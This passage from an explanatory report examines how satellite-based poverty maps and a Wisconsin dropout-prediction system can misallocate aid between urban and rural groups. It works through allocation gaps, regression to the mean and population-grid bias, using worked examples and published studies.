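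One of their tests bears indirectly on the question. They predicted how much the wealth of each place had changed over a decade, and Tempov explained 69 per cent of the variation in Malawi and 46 per cent in Mozambique. Several rival models that had predicted wealth levels well did little better than chance. A model can't do well on this test simply by recognising places that were already towns, because a town that was richer than a village in both censuses didn't necessarily see a larger change in wealth. It could still do well partly by detecting new buildings, if places that grew also became richer. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't replace a test within each group.

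Pettersson and colleagues report an overall R² of 0.75 for their model, but they don't give the between-group share, which is needed to calculate R²_within. R²_within would be 0.64 if the urban label explained 30 per cent of the variance in their data, and 0.50 if it explained half.

When the authors used the predictions to sort neighbourhoods into those below and above a wealth index of 20, the model wrongly put 20 per cent of the poorer neighbourhoods above the line and 13 per cent of the others below it. To keep both error rates at 5 per cent, the model had to leave about three in ten neighbourhoods undecided. These rates are averages across towns and villages. The authors warn that their guarantees may not hold for every subgroup, and suggest calibrating separately for groups with enough data.

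*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests towns and villages separately, using 2,664 urban and 4,871 rural places from a version of Yeh and colleagues' African dataset. It studies prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Intervals calibrated on a single group were too narrow and missed too many true values. The paper's method kept that share close to its target even for the group where it did worst. But an interval can contain the true value often enough just by being wide, so this result doesn't show that the model can rank villages.

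A better overall score doesn't guarantee much improvement where a model was least accurate. Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Heterogeneity in Machine Learning-Based Poverty Mapping*, found that models that account for location improved overall accuracy but only marginally improved predictions in areas where they had been inaccurate. They called for more representative training data and better satellite proxies, especially for poor and rural regions. Until developers publish results by group, a programme has to check each group's results itself, using surveyed places that the model did not train on.

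### The Wisconsin school dropout system

When a model makes predictions about people, a high score can also come from differences between groups. Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, attendance and characteristics of the school, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time.

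In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-grade pupils. The system sorted pupils well, as nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk.

The researchers then asked how much of this accuracy depended on data about individual pupils. They trained two new models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on 40,000 others. One model used all the data, while the other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and median income. Each model identified the 11 per cent of pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating.

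About 90 per cent of all pupils in the state graduate on time. That compares with 61 per cent of the pupils the full model picked and 68 per cent of those the school-and-district model picked. Among 1,000 pupils, roughly 100 would not graduate on time. The full model's 110 picks would include about 43 of them, and the other model's would include about 35.

Adding facts about individual students reduced the squared error by 9.6 per cent. The gain looks larger when measured by the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen non-graduate, which rose from about 0.80 to about 0.89. School and district therefore account for much of the accuracy, but individual facts still improve it.

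Even the full model gave most pupils in the same school nearly the same prediction. Perdomo and colleagues attribute this to segregation between districts. Five of the more than 500 high schools in the state accounted for 10 per cent of all dropouts.

They don't regard this as a reason to build a better model of individuals, because they think the state could do about as much good by directing help to struggling schools. They consider help that raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. This is close to their estimate of a high-risk label's effect, although that estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12 points. If the help works equally well for pupils with a 61 per cent and a 68 per cent chance of graduating, choosing pupils with either model produces the same number of extra graduates. The school-based approach is also cheaper and easier to explain.

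The school-and-district model mainly disadvantages struggling pupils in good districts. About 10 per cent of the pupils in the test fell outside its high-risk group, even though the full model gave them less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating. The assumption that help works equally well is also hard to check because nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out.

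### When telling town from country is enough

A similar defence applies to poverty maps. Knowing whether a place is urban or rural helps predict its wealth, and for some decisions a programme needs little more information than that.

If the programme had enough money for 600 of the 1,000 places, the label-only model would lead it to select every village, and about 550 of these would be among the 600 poorest places. Recall would be 92 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when there was money for only 200. The model and its R² of 0.60 are the same in both cases, but with the larger budget the cut-off falls close to the boundary between villages and towns. A government deciding whether to build clinics across the whole countryside or in the cities could reasonably use such a map.

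The Wisconsin argument is weaker for cash transfers. It depends on help doing as much good for the pupils the cruder model picks as for those the better model picks. A cash payment probably does more good in a very poor village than in one slightly below average, so choosing villages by lot would waste some of its value.

Most programmes can't afford to include the whole countryside, and some work only in towns, as those in Nigeria and Malawi did. For a programme confined to towns, a national R² is a poor guide to the map's usefulness. The relevant measure is recall among urban places at the cut-off the programme will use.

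## When a group gets too much or too little

A nationwide aid programme has to rank towns against villages. It can get this wrong even if its map ranks towns correctly against other towns and villages correctly against other villages. The allocation gap measures this error as the share of aid a group gets when aid is allocated using the predictions, minus the share it would get using ground truth. If villages should get 94 per cent of the aid but get only 90 per cent, their allocation gap is −4 percentage points.

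Aiken and colleagues describe two opposing causes of unfair allocation. Regression to the mean makes villages look richer than they are, so they get too little. Reliance on urbanisation makes poor urban places look like ordinary towns, so villages get too much. Both can affect the same map, and a single ratio determines which has the larger effect, at least if wealth follows a bell curve in each group and varies equally in both.

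### The standardised-gap condition

Let p be the rural share of places and q the share of all places that the programme selects. D is the standardised gap, the distance between the urban and rural averages counted in spreads (standard deviations within a group). Write z for the distance of the cut-off from the rural average, also in spreads. The same cut-off then lies z − D spreads from the urban average. If Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z, then

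p Φ(z) + (1 − p) Φ(z − D) = q

The first term is the share of all places that are villages below the cut-off, and the second is the same share for towns. If every selected place gets the same amount, the villages' share of the aid is p Φ(z) / q.

If D grows while p and q stay the same, the towns move up, away from the cut-off, and fewer of them fall below it. To select the same number of places, the programme has to raise the cut-off, which brings in more villages. The rural share of the aid therefore always rises with D. The national average and the units of wealth don't appear in the equation.

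The same equation applies to the predictions, using the predicted standardised gap between urban and rural areas. If this gap is larger than the true one, rural areas get too much and the programme misses some of the urban poor. If it is smaller, rural areas get too little. If the two gaps are equal, each group gets its correct share, even if the map is inaccurate in other ways.

Villages get too much when the predictions keep a larger share of the true urban-rural gap than of the true spread. For example, a map that keeps 80 per cent of the gap but only 50 per cent of the spread has a standardised gap 1.6 times the true one.

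### Two models with opposite errors

A made-up country has 1,000 places, of which 640 are rural. The urban average is 1.10 higher than the rural one and the spread is 0.85 in both groups, so D is 1.29. Aiken and colleagues' figures for the Philippines imply nearly the same values. The programme can help 200 places. The equation gives a cut-off 0.54 spreads below the rural average, and the 200 poorest places are 188 villages and 12 towns.

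Model P has the urban or rural label of every place and can detect a quarter of the variance within each group. Its best prediction for a place is the group's average plus whatever difference from that average it can detect. It therefore reproduces the whole gap of 1.10 between the groups' averages, but its predictions within each group have a spread of only √0.25 × 0.85, or about 0.42.

Model Q has no label and mistakes some towns for villages, but it captures more of the other differences in wealth. Its gap and spread are both 0.70. Within each group, its predictions correlate with true wealth at 0.71.

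| | Gap | Spread | Standardised gap | Villages selected | Towns selected | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 188 | 12 | |
| Model P | 1.10 | 0.42 | 2.6 | 200 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Model Q | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 180 | 20 | 0.60 |

Model P selects no towns. To be selected, a town would need a prediction about three spreads below the urban average, which hardly ever happens among 360 towns. If a town and a village have exactly the same wealth, the town's prediction is on average about 0.8 higher, which is three quarters of the gap. Model Q gives towns too much, 10 per cent of the aid instead of 6, although its R² is much better.

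The models differ in what they predict when they are uncertain. If model P can't detect how a village differs from other villages, it predicts something close to the rural average, so the gap between the urban and rural predictions remains. If model Q can't distinguish a small town from a large village, it predicts something between the urban and rural averages, so the gap shrinks.

Actual images vary in how clearly they distinguish urban places from rural ones. Aiken and colleagues tested their model for predicting whether a place is urban on urban-rural pairs. It gave the urban place the higher score in 99 per cent of pairs in the United States, but in only 79 per cent in Mexico. A clear distinction makes an error like model P's possible but doesn't guarantee it. In Peru, where the figure was 96 per cent, villages got too little aid in the researchers' simulation.

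The choice of training target can make a model rely more heavily on urbanisation as a proxy for wealth. P. Algama and colleagues trained their Sri Lankan model to recognise divisions below a fixed level of the asset index, and all 1,925 of those divisions were rural. A model trained on such labels has no examples of poor urban places, so it treats any sign of a town as evidence against poverty. The researchers warn that urban poverty may exist even though this index shows no poor urban divisions, and that targeting within cities needs a measure that captures it.

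### When regression to the mean does harm

Regression to the mean is very common in satellite-based maps. In their work on correcting it, Pettersson and colleagues describe it with a straight line:

ŷ = k·y + m + e

Here y is the wealth in the survey, ŷ is the prediction, m is a constant and e is random error. A k below 1 means the predictions are too close together. In the African models k averaged 0.79, so two places 10 points apart in the survey were on average about 8 points apart in the predictions.

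These models had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76, which is similar to k. This is expected if a model successfully minimises squared error, because its errors are then uncorrelated with its predictions. The covariance between prediction and truth therefore equals the variance of the predictions, and dividing this by the variance of the truth gives both k and R². A map with an R² of 0.75 should have a k of about 0.75, and only a perfect map would have no shrinkage.

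One source of shrinkage is error in the inputs. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, works this out for astronomy, where models estimate the properties of stars from their light. With a single input, the error multiplies the fitted slope by

λ = 1 / (1 + (σ_x / σ_range)²)

where σ_x is the size of the measurement error and σ_range is the true spread of the input. An error one tenth as large as the spread lowers the slope by 1 per cent, and an error as large as the spread halves it. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't help. Errors in the target don't bias the slope either.

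Image features contain errors of this kind, partly because DHS shifts the positions it publishes. The formula also suggests that the figure of 0.79 is slightly too low, because survey wealth is the noisy input when researchers regress predictions on it. If sampling error made up 5 per cent of the variance in survey wealth, the slope against true wealth would be about 0.83.

Shrinkage alone does not change the ranking. If a map multiplied every true value in the example by 0.79, the gap would fall to 0.87 and the spread to 0.67. The standardised gap would still be 1.29, and the programme would select the same 188 villages and 12 towns.

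A correct ranking is not enough for a programme that helps every place below a fixed level of wealth. Suppose the programme draws the line at the true value that separates the poorest 200 places from the rest, and the map keeps the places in the right order but shrinks all values towards the national average by the same factor. Only 140 places would then fall below the line, 134 of them villages, and the other 60 poor places would lose their aid.

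For a programme with a fixed number of places, the harm comes from the random error e. Suppose e has a standard deviation of σ and is unrelated to wealth or urbanisation. If the true gap is d and the true spread is s, the predicted gap is k·d and the predicted spread is √(k²s² + σ²). Without the error, k would cancel when the gap is divided by the spread, but the error makes the spread larger than k·s, so this standardised gap is too small and villages get too few places.

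This happens because many more towns are above the cut-off than below it. In the example, 348 towns are too well off to qualify and 12 qualify, so random errors move more towns into the programme than out of it. Aiken and colleagues simulated this process by adding random noise to true wealth, with variance equal to their map's squared error. Their Philippine map had an R² of 0.47. In the made-up country, equivalent noise would lower the standardised gap to 0.98, and the programme would select 179 villages and 21 towns, almost the same as with model Q.

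Regression to the mean is therefore a slightly misleading name for the first cause. Villages lose aid only if the gap shrinks more than the spread does, or if noise widens the spread. When the spread shrinks more than the gap, as in model P, villages gain. The straight-line equation can't produce model P if e is unrelated to urbanisation. Model P requires errors that are systematically higher for towns than for equally wealthy villages.

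### How the budget changes the error

The direction of the error depends only on the standardised gaps, but its size also depends on how many places the programme can afford. The table shows how many of the selected places are towns; the rest are villages.

| Places selected | Towns, by true wealth | Towns, by model P | Towns, by model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
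| 400 | 45 | 4 | 63 |
| 640 | 122 | 46 | 145 |
| 800 | 205 | 164 | 222 |

If the programme can fund only 50 places, nearly all the aid should go to villages, and neither model makes large errors. Model P misses 41 towns when the programme selects 400 places and about 75 when it selects 640, which is the total number of villages. Above 640, the error shrinks because few villages are left for the model to rank ahead of towns. A programme that expands from 200 places to 400 may therefore need a new check, even if the map hasn't changed.

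### When wealth varies more in towns

The equation assumes the same spread in both groups, but a city can contain both slums and rich suburbs. Suppose the spread in the example were 1.00 among towns and 0.75 among villages, with the same gap and almost the same total variance. The 200 poorest places would then be 178 villages and 22 towns. A map that showed a spread of 0.85 in both groups would still select 188 villages and 12 towns. Towns would get just over half their share, even though the map's gap and average spread were right.

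The difference matters most for small programmes. Only one of the 50 poorest places is a town when the spreads are equal, but about five are with the wider urban spread. No single ratio can show whether a group gets too much or too little here, so an auditor has to compare the predicted spread with the true spread within each group.

Aiken and colleagues' published figures allow a check of the equal-spread equation against real ground truth. From each country's rural share and its correlation between wealth and urbanisation, the equation gives a rural share of the poorest fifth. In six of the ten countries the result is within one percentage point of the true share. In the other four it is too high:

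| Country | Rural share of the poorest fifth, by the equation | True rural share |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 96% | 89% |
| Kenya | 95% | 91% |
| Philippines | 94% | 90% |
| United States | 62% | 50% |

All four have more poor urban places than the equation implies. Either wider inequality among urban places or distributions that aren't bell-shaped would explain this. In the African data used in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, urban and rural wealth have very different distributions, and the rural one is more skewed. The equation is therefore a good guide to the direction of an error, but a programme should calculate the actual shares from survey data where it has them.

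Unequal noise can have a similar effect even if the groups are equally wealthy. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies the selection of job or college candidates from two groups of equal quality. The selector's estimates are right on average for both groups but noisier for one. The group with noisier estimates gets too many places if the selector takes fewer than half of the candidates, and too few if the selector takes more than half.

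The same logic applies to choosing the poorest places. If 500 towns and 500 villages have the same average wealth, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the estimates are exact for towns but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 for villages, the 200 lowest estimates belong to 120 villages and 80 towns. The 200 poorest places are actually 100 villages and 100 towns. If the programme selects 800 places, it takes 380 villages and 420 towns instead of 400 of each.

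Emelianov and colleagues assume that the selector ranks the raw estimates. A well-fitted regression with access to the urban label would instead move uncertain predictions towards the group's average, making them less spread out for the noisier group. In the example, a programme with money for 200 places would then select 80 villages and 120 towns, the reverse of the earlier result. Knowing that a map is less accurate for villages therefore isn't enough to tell whether they get too much or too little.

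### When the map moves to a new area

A model learns how much richer towns are in the places it was trained on. Elsewhere, the difference may be larger or smaller. With r for the correlation between wealth and the urban label, the standardised gap is

D = r / √((1 − r²) p (1 − p))

In Aiken and colleagues' ten countries, r ranges from 0.28 in the United States to 0.77 in Colombia and Peru. The standardised gap is about 0.6 in the United States and 2.6 in Colombia. Part of this difference may arise because wealth is measured by income in the United States and by an asset index in Colombia.

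Suppose a map gives each group its correct share in the made-up country, and a programme uses it in two other regions with the same proportion of villages. In the first region, towns are 0.50 richer than villages, and the 200 poorest places are 162 villages and 38 towns. In the second, towns are 1.70 richer, and the 200 poorest places are 198 villages and 2 towns. If the standardised gap in the predictions stays at 1.29, the programme selects 188 villages and 12 towns in both regions. Villages' share of the selected places is then 13 percentage points too high in the first region and 5 too low in the second.

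In practice, the predictions would probably adjust somewhat, because towns in the first region might also look poorer from above. But images show roofs and roads more directly than wealth, so a model can easily carry over too much of the old difference. A model trained on many countries can make a similar error in any country where the urban-rural wealth gap is far from the average.

Algama and colleagues trained their model on eight of Sri Lanka's nine provinces at a time and tested it on the ninth. The model identified 94 per cent of the poorest quarter of divisions in Western Province but only 46 per cent in Northern Province. The test doesn't isolate the effect of urbanisation, and the researchers mention infrastructure, livelihoods, the history of conflict and phone coverage as possible explanations.

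Pettersson and colleagues (2026) note that the guarantees for their prediction intervals hold only if the data used to calibrate a map resemble the area where a programme uses it. They recommend budgeting for a small, recent survey in each new region. The survey would need to include enough towns as well as villages to reveal a change in the standardised gap.

### Right shares, wrong places

An allocation gap of zero means only that each group gets the right amount of aid in total. If a programme in the made-up country picked 188 villages and 12 towns at random, both groups would get their correct share, but the programme would reach only about 56 of the 200 poorest places.

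Model P reaches about 102 of them, all villages. Stretching its predictions within each group until the spread is 0.85, without reordering the villages or the towns, corrects the standardised gap. The programme then selects 188 villages and 12 towns, and reaches about 97 poor villages and two or three poor towns, or about 100 poor places in all. This removes the allocation gap but slightly lowers recall. Poor towns are rare and the model is bad at finding them, so most of the slots that move to towns go to towns that aren't poor.

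A group can get too much aid while many of its poorest places get none. Model Q selects 20 towns although only 12 towns are among the 200 poorest places, and it still leaves out about 6 of those 12. People in the towns left out gain nothing from the extra aid to other towns. Model Q reaches about 122 of the 200 poorest places, more than model P, but most of its 78 mistakes are villages it chose in place of poorer villages.

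The two harms need separate measures. The allocation gap measures errors in the groups' shares, and recall within each group measures errors in the choice of places. Recall is hard to compare between groups, however, because poor places are harder to find where they are rare. Of the villages, 29 per cent are among the 200 poorest places, compared with only 3 per cent of the towns. As a result, the stretched version of model P finds 52 per cent of the poor villages but only 21 per cent of the poor towns, even though its predictions correlate equally well with wealth in both groups.

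When the distribution of risk differs between groups, a single cut-off will usually produce different error rates, whether or not the decisions are good. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality. Low recall among towns is a loss for the poor people who live there, but it doesn't show by itself that the model describes towns less accurately than villages.

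Within a group, the places most at risk are probably those that differ from their surroundings, such as a poor settlement in a prosperous district. Algama and colleagues compared each division's asset index with the average of its eight nearest neighbours. The prediction error was 10.8 per cent higher in the third of divisions that differed most than in the third that differed least. The relationship was weak overall, with a rank correlation of 0.08, and the comparison includes unusually rich divisions as well as unusually poor ones, so it doesn't measure how often the model misses poor enclaves. The researchers also told the model how each division's satellite data differed from its neighbours', but this barely changed the errors.

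## What happens when aid is allocated with these maps

Errors in a map can cause villages to get too much aid or too little. Aiken and colleagues simulated aid programmes in ten countries using real images and surveys. Villages got too little in eight countries and too much in the Philippines and the United States.

### The rural share of aid in ten countries

The researchers ran the same simple programme in each of their 100 random splits of a country's places. They picked the poorest fifth of the quarter used for testing twice, once by predicted wealth and once by surveyed wealth, and compared the rural shares of the two lists.

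The table gives the average results, with both gaps in percentage points. The last column averages the gap over every possible budget, from a programme that helps almost nobody to one that helps every place.

| Country | Rural share by survey | Rural share by map | Allocation gap | Gap averaged over all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 88.9% | 84.7% | −4.2 | −2.2 |
| Honduras | 99.7% | 96.3% | −3.5 | −1.0 |
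| India | 99.97% | 99.3% | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Indonesia | 97.8% | 96.5% | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Kenya | 90.9% | 87.6% | −3.3 | −2.3 |
| Mexico | 90.2% | 88.5% | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Nigeria | 93.1% | 90.7% | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| Peru | 97.4% | 92.4% | −4.9 | −1.5 |
| Philippines | 90.3% | 93.6% | +3.3 | +3.0 |
| United States | 50.0% | 52.1% | +2.1 | +2.4 |

The error has the same direction in both gap columns for every country, so its direction doesn't depend on the choice of the poorest fifth, but its size does. Mexico, for example, has one of the smaller gaps at the 20 per cent cut-off but the largest average shortfall for villages across all budgets.

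A shift of a few percentage points can be a small fraction of one group's aid and a large fraction of the other's. In Peru, villages lose about 5 per cent of the aid they should get, while towns get nearly three times their correct share. In the Philippines, towns should get 9.7 per cent of the aid but get 6.4 per cent. They lose about a third of their aid, the largest fraction lost by any group in the ten countries.

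Nearly all of the poorest places in India and Honduras are rural, so a map could give villages at most 0.03 points too much in India and 0.3 in Honduras. A negative gap in these countries is therefore weak evidence of how the map treats towns and villages in general. The results for Colombia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria are more informative because villages there could have gained 7 to 11 points.

The simulated programmes were also small. In Peru, the quarter of the data used for testing has about 283 places, and the poorest fifth of those is about 57, so a gap of 4.9 points is fewer than three places per run. Averaging over 100 runs makes the figure steadier, and all ten gaps are statistically significant in a t test. But the runs reshuffle a single survey, so they don't measure how much the result would change if interviewers had visited other places.

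### Comparing the maps with random error

Even a map with purely random errors would shift aid between towns and villages. To find out how much of the allocation gap comes from random error, Aiken and colleagues ran the same programme on the baseline described earlier, which adds random noise as large as the satellite map's errors to true wealth. The noise is unrelated to images or urbanisation, so the baseline shows how a map of the same overall quality would allocate aid if its errors were random.

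If such noise were so large that it hid all differences in wealth, the programme would in effect pick places at random, and the rural share of the aid would equal the rural share of all places, which is 64 per cent in the Philippines. Smaller amounts of noise should move the share only part of the way from its true value of 90 per cent towards 64, but the satellite map raises it to 94. In the United States, noise should lower the rural share from 50 per cent towards 42, but the satellite map raises it to 52.

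The researchers conclude that in these two countries the unfairness comes from errors specific to the satellite predictions, not from a general loss of accuracy. The comparison doesn't identify those errors, which could come from what the images show, from how the regression uses that information, or from both.

The standardised-gap equation gives a rough idea of how much noise alone would do in each country. If wealth has a total variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 1 − R², and the variance within groups is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between wealth and the urban label. The noise therefore reduces the standardised gap D to

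D_noise = D / √(1 + (1 − R²) / (1 − r²))

The equation gives one rural share for D and another for D_noise, and the difference between them is the allocation gap expected from noise. These figures are estimates from the published correlations, not the researchers' simulated values.

| Country | Standardised gap | Allocation gap expected from noise | Allocation gap of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.6 | −4 | +2.1 |
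| Mexico | 1.2 | −4 | −1.7 |
| Philippines | 1.3 | −5 | +3.3 |
| Nigeria | 1.4 | −4 | −2.4 |
| Kenya | 1.5 | −4 | −3.3 |
| India | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Indonesia | 2.1 | −4 | −1.3 |
| Honduras | 2.4 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Peru | 2.5 | −6 | −4.9 |
| Colombia | 2.6 | −9 | −4.2 |

The American estimate is probably too large, because the equation overstates the rural share there. A version fitted to the true share gives about −2, which still has the opposite sign from the map's gap.

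In six of the eight countries where villages get too little aid, a map with random errors would give them even less. Aiken and colleagues found the same tendency in their own baseline. Something in the satellite maps seems to favour villages and partly offset the effect of random errors. In the Philippines and the United States, it more than offsets that effect.

### Testing the two explanations

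Aiken and colleagues attribute the results to the two opposing causes introduced earlier. Regression to the mean reduces aid to villages, while reliance on urbanisation reduces aid to poor towns. They think regression to the mean usually has the larger effect where wealth and urbanisation are strongly correlated, and reliance on urbanisation has the larger effect where the correlation is weaker. They expect both to affect allocation in most countries.

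The correlation between wealth and the urban label doesn't neatly separate countries where villages get too much aid from those where they get too little. It is 0.53 in the Philippines, where villages get too much, but 0.51 in Mexico and 0.35 in India, where they get too little.

India is the easier exception to explain. Its correlation is low largely because so few of its places are urban, and its standardised gap is slightly larger than Kenya's or Nigeria's. There was also almost no room for Indian villages to get too much aid.

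Mexico is still an exception because its standardised gap is slightly smaller than that of the Philippines. But the condition in the previous section also depends on how much of the gap and of the spread the predictions keep. Urban and rural places are harder to tell apart in the Mexican images than in those of any other country in the study, and the Mexican map explains more of the variance within groups than any other map, so it probably keeps much of the spread and loses much of the gap. Towns are easier to identify with the Philippine map, which explains only about half as much of the variance within groups, so the opposite result is plausible.

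The condition also fits the finding that, in all ten countries, the maps put towns too low on average and villages too high. The predicted gap between the two averages is therefore always smaller than the true one, even in the Philippines and the United States. If wealth in those two countries roughly follows the pattern the equation assumes, their villages can get too much aid only because the spread within groups shrank by an even larger factor than the gap did.

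Peru, Honduras and Colombia do not fit the pattern in the made-up country well. Their images distinguish urban from rural areas very well, but their maps explain only 20 to 26 per cent of the variance within groups. In this they resemble model P, which gave every place in the programme to villages, yet villages in all three countries got too little aid.

The likely reason is that a few unusual towns can decide the result when almost no town is truly poor. About 0.9 per cent of Peru's urban places belong to the poorest fifth of all places according to the survey, compared with about 2.5 per cent according to the map, so the whole allocation gap comes from roughly one urban place in sixty. These could be small settlements that Peru's official definition counts as urban but that look like villages from above. A bell curve cannot represent such a small cluster, so the averages and spreads could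 satisfy the condition for giving villages too much while the few places near the cut-off produced the opposite error.

Aiken and colleagues don't report how far apart the urban and rural predictions are or how much they vary within each group, so readers can't check the condition directly from their results. They test the two causes with other statistics, calculated across the 100 random splits. The two causes explain why errors can go in either direction, but they are less useful for predicting the direction in a new country.

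### Why Nigerian villages look too poor but get too little

Aiken and colleagues also measured whether each map ranks rural places too high or too low in wealth on average. In Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Peru, rural places rank too high and get too little aid. In the Philippines and the United States, they rank too low and get too much. In Honduras and Indonesia, the ranking errors show no clear difference between urban and rural places, but rural places still get too little aid.

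Nigeria is unusual because its map, on average, ranks villages as poorer than they are, yet allocating aid with it gives them 2.4 points too little. An example with six villages and four towns, where rank 1 is the poorest place, shows how this can happen.

| | Ranks of the villages | Ranks of the towns |
|---|---|---|
| True wealth | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Predicted wealth | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2, 8, 9, 10 |

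The map lowers the villages' average rank from 4.5 to about 4.3, making them look slightly poorer, because it ranks the two richest villages too low. Neither of those villages is near the cut-off for aid, so their lower ranks don't increase the villages' share. A programme with money for two places should pick two villages, but the map leads it to pick one village and one town.

With money for six, seven or eight places, the same map would select one village too many. Nigeria's real map must also select too many villages at some larger budgets, because it ranks villages too low on average, and that can happen only if it selects too many of them in total across all budgets. A programme in Nigeria that helped half the country could therefore select too many villages, even though one that helped the poorest fifth would select too few.

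An auditor who checks only average errors would miss this. Average errors in predicted wealth are even less informative, because they had the same direction in all ten countries, while the direction of the allocation gaps varied. The useful check is to count the urban and rural places on both lists at the cut-off the programme will use.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulated programmes are simpler than real ones because they give every selected place the same amount, regardless of how many people live there. Suppose urban places in Peru had twice as many inhabitants as rural ones, and the programme paid a fixed amount per person. Towns' correct share would be about 5 per cent, but they would receive 14 per cent if aid were allocated with the map. The allocation gap for villages would be about −9 points instead of −4.9.

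The comparison also depends on how a place is defined. Most of the surveys use clusters, but the Mexican data use municipalities and the Indian data use villages and towns. Aiken and colleagues merged small neighbouring Indian villages, reducing the number of rural units from 522,344 to 59,832, and left the towns as they were. This made the units large enough for the images, but it also reduced the rural share of all places from over 99 per cent to 94. The Indian consumption figures treated as true are estimates for small areas, so errors in them could affect the comparison.

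All ten maps use the same kind of image features and the same regression. A neural network trained on the images might keep more of the differences within towns and villages, and its allocation gaps could differ. The images date from 2019 and the oldest survey from 2010, although the researchers found no clear relationship between this time difference and accuracy.

Random splits also make the test fairly easy, because a test village often has training villages nearby. The researchers chose random splits because programmes commonly use maps in countries that surveys already cover. The errors could be much larger in a region with no survey.

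The study compares only urban and rural areas, as each country defines them. Mexico, for example, counts a municipality as rural if most of its people live in communities of fewer than 2,500. An urban-rural comparison can't reveal how errors differ between regions or religious groups. The researchers recommend studying such differences within a single country, where local knowledge can help decide which groups to compare.

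Differences by gender are harder to study with these maps than differences between town and country. Goodman, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable AI*, examined whether the models perform differently by gender, which they say nobody had investigated before. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict asset wealth from satellite and other geospatial data. A town and a village look different from above, but a map that predicts one value per place gives neighbouring households the same prediction, whoever heads them. The map can still make larger errors for households headed by women, if they tend to be poorer than their neighbours or to live in places where the map is less accurate. An audit by gender therefore needs household data as well as averages for each place.

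### Evidence from East Africa, Nigeria and India

More recently, Ru and colleagues tested ordinary machine learning and spatial models in East Africa. When the models predicted welfare in unsurveyed areas, they overestimated it in poor regions, rural areas and economies that depend on a single sector. They tended to underestimate it in richer, more urban and more diversified economies.

The spatial models left these biases largely in place, even though they can account for the same road or roof meaning different things in different regions. This suggests that the inputs lack information about poor rural places, which a more flexible model can't make up for. In the journal version of their study, Ru and colleagues advise development agencies to invest in more inclusive data collection as well as better methods.

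These biases are in the same direction as the average errors in the ten countries, and part of the rural bias may be regression to the mean. Because of these biases, villages would miss out on aid in a programme that helps every place below a fixed level of welfare, but we can't tell from them what would happen in a programme that helps a fixed number of places.

In Nigeria, the map that Smythe and Blumenstock evaluated agreed well with a separate survey, but a correlation across all wards can't show whether towns or villages would get too much aid. This limitation hardly matters for Nigeria's actual programme, which worked only in towns and mainly risked choosing the wrong wards there.

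In *Under the radar* (2021), Lukas Kondmann and Xiao Xiang Zhu examined bias in estimates of poverty and electrification across villages in rural India. Comparing villages with one another can reveal errors that average out in a comparison between town and country. This is particularly useful in India, where nearly all of the poorest places are rural and an aid programme mainly has to decide which villages to choose.

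A map that looks right can still be a poor guide to who should get aid. Algama and colleagues' predicted map of Sri Lanka closely resembled the reference map, with poverty in the northern and north-central interior and wealth along the western coast. They caution that the resemblance doesn't rule out statistical artefacts or show that the map can identify poor households.

### Counting the people in each place

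Many programmes also need to know how many people live in a place, and errors in that number multiply errors in wealth. The number of poor people is

poor people = population × poverty rate

If a map underestimates a village's poverty rate by 20 per cent and its population by 30 per cent, the estimated number of poor people is 56 per cent of the true number (0.8 × 0.7). A programme that allocates its budget in proportion to such estimates would give the village little more than half of what it should get.

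Where there is no recent local count, programmes often use gridded population datasets. These divide a country into small squares and spread census totals over them, usually with the help of satellite images of buildings, lights or roads. They may therefore count some residents of a village that is hard to see from above as living in a more visible settlement nearby.

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, checked these grids against records of people displaced by dams. When a large dam floods a valley, the authorities normally record how many people have to move. The researchers compared these figures for 307 dams in 35 countries with the population that five datasets had placed in the same areas before the flooding. For the Na Hang reservoir in Vietnam, which filled in 2008 and displaced 4,000 people,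 they used the grids for 2000.

They measured bias by adding up all the areas:

bias = (Σ predicted − Σ reported) / Σ reported

The error ranged from −53 per cent for WorldPop, a dataset from the University of Southampton, to −84 per cent for GHS-POP, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. WorldPop's error shrank from about −80 per cent for 2000 to −32 per cent for 2010. The study had no dam records for testing later grids.

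Láng-Ritter and colleagues thought incomplete censuses were a likely cause and asked whether world population figures might miss a significant number of people. Other population researchers have disputed both their method and this suggestion.

Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted*, point out that an error of this size across the whole countryside would mean 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted people. They think some residents had left long before the grids' reference year. At the Brombachsee, a German reservoir that took almost 30 years to complete, the authorities bought up the settlements soon after the project began. The people who left would still appear in the resettlement total, making the grids' counts look too low. Láng-Ritter and colleagues repeated their analysis with grids from five years earlier and found similar results, but those grids wouldn't be early enough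 for a project like this one.

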